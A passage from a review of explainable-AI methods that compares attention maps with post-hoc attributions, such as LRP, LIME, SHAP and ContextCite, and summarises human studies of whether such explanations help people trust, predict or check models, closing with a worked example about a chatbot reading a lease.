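Designers can also train attention to be more informative. *CAR-MIL* (2026) describes a way to do this using counterfactuals. On synthetic data where the true evidence was known, the resulting attention weights identified it better than ordinary attention or single-patch scores computed for an ordinary model.

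All these tests on real slides concern what a model uses. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues tested whether the maps also match the tissue. They trained a model to predict a gene's total activity in a region of a breast cancer slide, then compared its maps with the gene's measured activity in each patch, which the model had not seen. LRP, integrated gradients and single-patch scores had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 with the measured activity of the gene FASN on three of four slides. For ERBB2, the correlations ranged from about 0.15 to 0.64. Attention maps did consistently worse. The experiment covers only four slides and two genes, chosen partly because the model could predict them.

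The last example from Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues shows how a faithful map can still mislead. Their model used slides of head and neck tumours to predict whether a patient's cancer was linked to the human papillomavirus (HPV). They took the 10% of patches with the highest LRP scores on each HPV-positive slide and grouped the slides by the cells in those patches. In one group, the patches contained many immune cells inside the tumour, a known sign of HPV. In another, the immune cells were outside the tumour, and every slide came from the tonsil. HPV-related tumours often arise there, so the model may have been detecting tonsil tissue instead of the infection.

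A third group included five HPV-positive slides on which a pathologist found none of the usual signs. The model may have detected a sign of HPV that pathologists do not know, or another shortcut like the tonsil. LRP can show where to look, but to tell which it was, someone would have to check whether the same tissue pattern also occurs in HPV-negative tumours from the same sites.

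## Whether either kind of explanation helps its reader

A faithful explanation is of little use if the reader draws the wrong conclusion from it, so researchers have tested explanations on people. Their experiments measure four outcomes. The first is trust, the belief that a model is reliable. The second is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the model's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. The other two are the ability to predict what the model will do with a new input and the ability to find its errors.

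A plausible heatmap can raise trust without improving the other three. Suppose a classifier calls a review negative and the map highlights "dreadful". Readers recognise their own reason and conclude that the model judges reviews as they do, but they would have expected a negative verdict without the map. To predict the model's mistakes, they need to know where its reasons differ from theirs, and a map that looks sensible doesn't show them this. In *ICE*, highlights that matched human evidence were no more faithful than others.

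*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a research team's review of its own work, reports that simple heatmaps often raised people's trust in a network but did not improve, or even worsened, their predictions of its output. Some earlier studies, however, found that nonsensical explanations lowered trust.

### Attention and post-hoc highlights compared

Only two experiments seem to have shown people attention-based and post-hoc highlights for the same task, and both predate 2025.

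Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, asked 30 crowdworkers to predict a BERT model's verdicts on film reviews. Each worker studied 40 reviews that showed the model's verdicts and had some words highlighted, then predicted its verdicts on 20 more without highlights, which could have given the answer away. The model was right on 93.5% of reviews, so workers could have predicted its verdicts well just by judging the sentiment themselves. To prevent this, Pruthi and colleagues chose reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them.

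Workers who had seen attention highlights predicted 69% of the verdicts correctly, compared with 68% for LIME and 75% for random highlights. None of these differences was statistically significant. Each group had only about ten workers, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but the results show no sign of one for either method.

Pruthi and colleagues also trained other networks to imitate the model, and attention highlights did help these students. After training on 2,000 reviews without highlights, a BERT student agreed with the model on 92.6% of new reviews. Agreement was also 92.6% after training with LIME's highlights, but 95.2% with attention's. Part of this gain may come from learning which words express sentiment, which helps a student imitate any accurate classifier. LIME was among the least helpful methods for these students, although it scored best on comprehensiveness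 and sufficiency for the same model. Good scores on these word-deletion tests may therefore not mean that a method helps a student learn to imitate the model.

Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol*, measured how quickly and accurately people labelled texts themselves when shading marked the words that attention, LIME, SHAP or a random generator had scored highly. Employees of a consulting firm each labelled 100 film texts by sentiment or genre. (The paper gives the total number of participants as 100 in one place and 200 in another.) In the sentiment task, people took an average of 10.5 seconds with attention, 10.8 with LIME, 10.7 with SHAP and 11.2 with random shading, and accuracy was between 95% and 96% throughout. In one of the two genre tasks, no method was significantly faster than random shading.

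Bhan and colleagues conclude that attention helps about as much as LIME and SHAP. But they used only texts that the model had classified correctly, and nobody had to predict the model's output. So a method could do well by highlighting words that people find telling, whether or not the model used them.

### Predicting a model from a map

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, wanted to test attention where it agrees with feature importance, so they chose image classification, where earlier studies had found such agreement. However, their network, which identified bird species, had no attention weights. Their "attention explanations" are heatmaps from five other methods, including LIME and LRP, so the experiment is evidence about post-hoc maps rather than attention weights.

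One study divided 180 students into nine groups. One group saw only images and the network's predictions, and each of the others also saw one type of explanation. The students then predicted which images the network would classify correctly. None of the five heatmap groups did significantly better than the group without explanations, and students rated the heatmaps' usefulness at only 1.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. Students did better with explanations based on concepts, such as stripes, or on changes to the image that would have altered the prediction.

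In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP on a model that sorted homes into three price classes. Their 46 participants had backgrounds in machine learning or data science. The main experiment used neutral feature labels such as "F1" because people in a trial had read their own ideas about features such as crime into the explanations. Comprehension scores did not differ significantly between LIME (11.4) and SHAP (13.7), nor did prediction scores (6.4 and 5.6).

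Participants then saw further explanations, of cases the model had got wrong and of contrasting cases. Correct predictions of the model's output rose from 20 to 31 out of 48 with LIME, and from 15 to 23 out of 44 with SHAP. Some of the gain could come from practice, since the test cases were the same both times. The experiment also had no control group without explanations, so it cannot show that LIME or SHAP helped at all. Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. Fifteen said the second of two comprehension tasks was easier, but none of them answered it correctly.

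Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, tried showing several explanations at once. An image network can often recognise an object from any of several regions, whereas a single heatmap suggests that one region is decisive. Their display presents up to three regions, each enough for a confident prediction, and shows how the network's confidence falls as parts of them are removed. They gave 60 engineering students ten pairs of partly covered images and asked which image in each pair the network would classify more confidently.

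Students with the new display got 8.6 of 10 questions right on average, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 for two kinds of single heatmap, where guessing would give 5. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes the gain as a rise from 57% to 86%, and adds that students took 70% longer than with ordinary heatmaps. Students were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong only if they had the new display. The test suited this display, which already shows what happens when parts of an image are missing, but the result still supports choosing an explanation that matches the reader's question.

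### How faithful a map has to be

If a heatmap must be faithful to help people predict a model's output, better faithfulness scores should lead to better predictions. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people and a simulated classifier. Each input was a wavy line, and its class depended on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. One group of participants saw a heatmap that marked that stretch. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap partly onto the wrong section of the line. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 new lines.

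| Overlap between the map and the decisive stretch | Average prediction accuracy | Participants who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the maps were nearly useless at 70% overlap. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, so a small gain in faithfulness may not matter to a reader. Even with perfect maps, many people stayed near chance while others did very well. People's ratings of the explanations were related to their prediction accuracy only when the maps were fully correct, so readers could not tell from their own impression that a faulty map was not helping them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that uninformative maps made people worse at predicting an image classifier than having no maps at all.

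### Explanations of language models

Recent studies of attributions for language models mostly ask people for their opinions. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), practitioners generally rated SHAP-style scores for coding tasks as faithful and useful. In *CafGa* (2025), people said a tool for building attributions improved their understanding. These ratings are weak evidence that attributions help, because they measure plausibility and do not test whether people could predict the model's outputs.

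In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's answers, using written explanations instead of heatmaps. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. The explanations improved predictions by both people and language models doing the same task, but the size of the gain depended strongly on how the related question differed from the original.

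However, reliance can change for the worse. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, right or wrong, while links to sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. In another experiment, with 400 people, highlighting the tokens about which the model was uncertain sometimes reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. This can happen if people also reject more right answers.

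*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that most closely resembles checking a chatbot's answer. The researchers gave 162 people answers that a language model had supposedly extracted from science articles, and 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group could consult the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search matched to the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer. The last two columns of the table are approximate values calculated from the average accuracy and acceptance rates in the paper.

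| Material for checking | Seconds per judgement | Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 4.1 | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 4.3 | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| Written explanation | 25.4 | 5.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but there was a large difference in the errors people missed. People who read the explanations accepted nearly all the answers, including more than half of the wrong ones. This is partly because the prompt told the explaining model to justify each answer, though its output sometimes contradicted a wrong one. People checked answers faster with the paragraphs than with the whole article, and were no more credulous. However, when an answer summarised several facts, people were most accurate with the whole article.

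People use evidence when they have it. In a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 64% of participants opened both available passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. *PaperTrail* (2026), which links each claim in an answer about research papers to its evidence, lowered people's trust in the language model but did not significantly change how much they relied on it.

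### Finding a fault in the model

Heatmaps have a better record with developers who look for faults and then test what they find. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a network trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to detect COVID-19. A high-resolution post-hoc map sometimes highlighted printed characters in the corner of the image, while a coarser map had highlighted only the chest. The team then confirmed that the network could diagnose some patients from the printed character alone. Removing the characters from the data made classifiers work better on new images.

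This is a single case without a comparison group, so it does not show how often maps reveal real faults or how often they lead developers to look for faults that do not exist. The map also raised only a suspicion, and the team had to run the network on altered images to confirm it.

### Which passage did the answer rely on?

Suppose a tenant gives a chatbot a long lease and asks how much notice is required. The chatbot answers "two months". Clause 4 sets two months, but an amendment near the end raises this to three. The tenant wants to know which passage the answer relied on. None of the experiments above gave readers a map of scores for this purpose, so we have to reason from how the scores work to what the tenant could conclude from one.

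An attention map, averaged over heads and layers, might be brightest on clause 4. The tenant could conclude that the heads drew heavily on that clause's positions as the model produced the answer, but not that the answer depended on the clause. Some clause will always be the brightest, even if the notice period came from the model's training and not from the lease. The amendment could be bright too, which would give the tenant a good reason to read it, but the map would not show that it counts against the answer. If the map used AT2's learned coefficients, the tenant could treat it as an estimate of which deletions would change the answer.

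A post-hoc map based on deletion, such as ContextCite's, supports a stronger conclusion. A high score for clause 4 means the model would be much less likely to answer "two months" without it. A negative score for the amendment means the amendment made this answer less likely, which is a good reason to read it. If every score is close to zero, the model may have answered from memory, or the lease may state the two months in several places. A gradient map supports a weaker conclusion than a deletion map because it does not measure the effect of removing a clause.

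Without a map, the tenant can also test whether the chatbot's answer depends on clause 4 by changing "two months" to "five months" in a copy of the clause and asking again in a new conversation. If the chatbot now repeatedly answers "five months", its answer depends on that clause.

Neither the maps nor this test can show that two months is correct. A faithful map would lead the tenant to clause 4, which matches the wrong answer. The tenant can find the amendment by searching the lease for every mention of notice, whichever passage the chatbot relied on.
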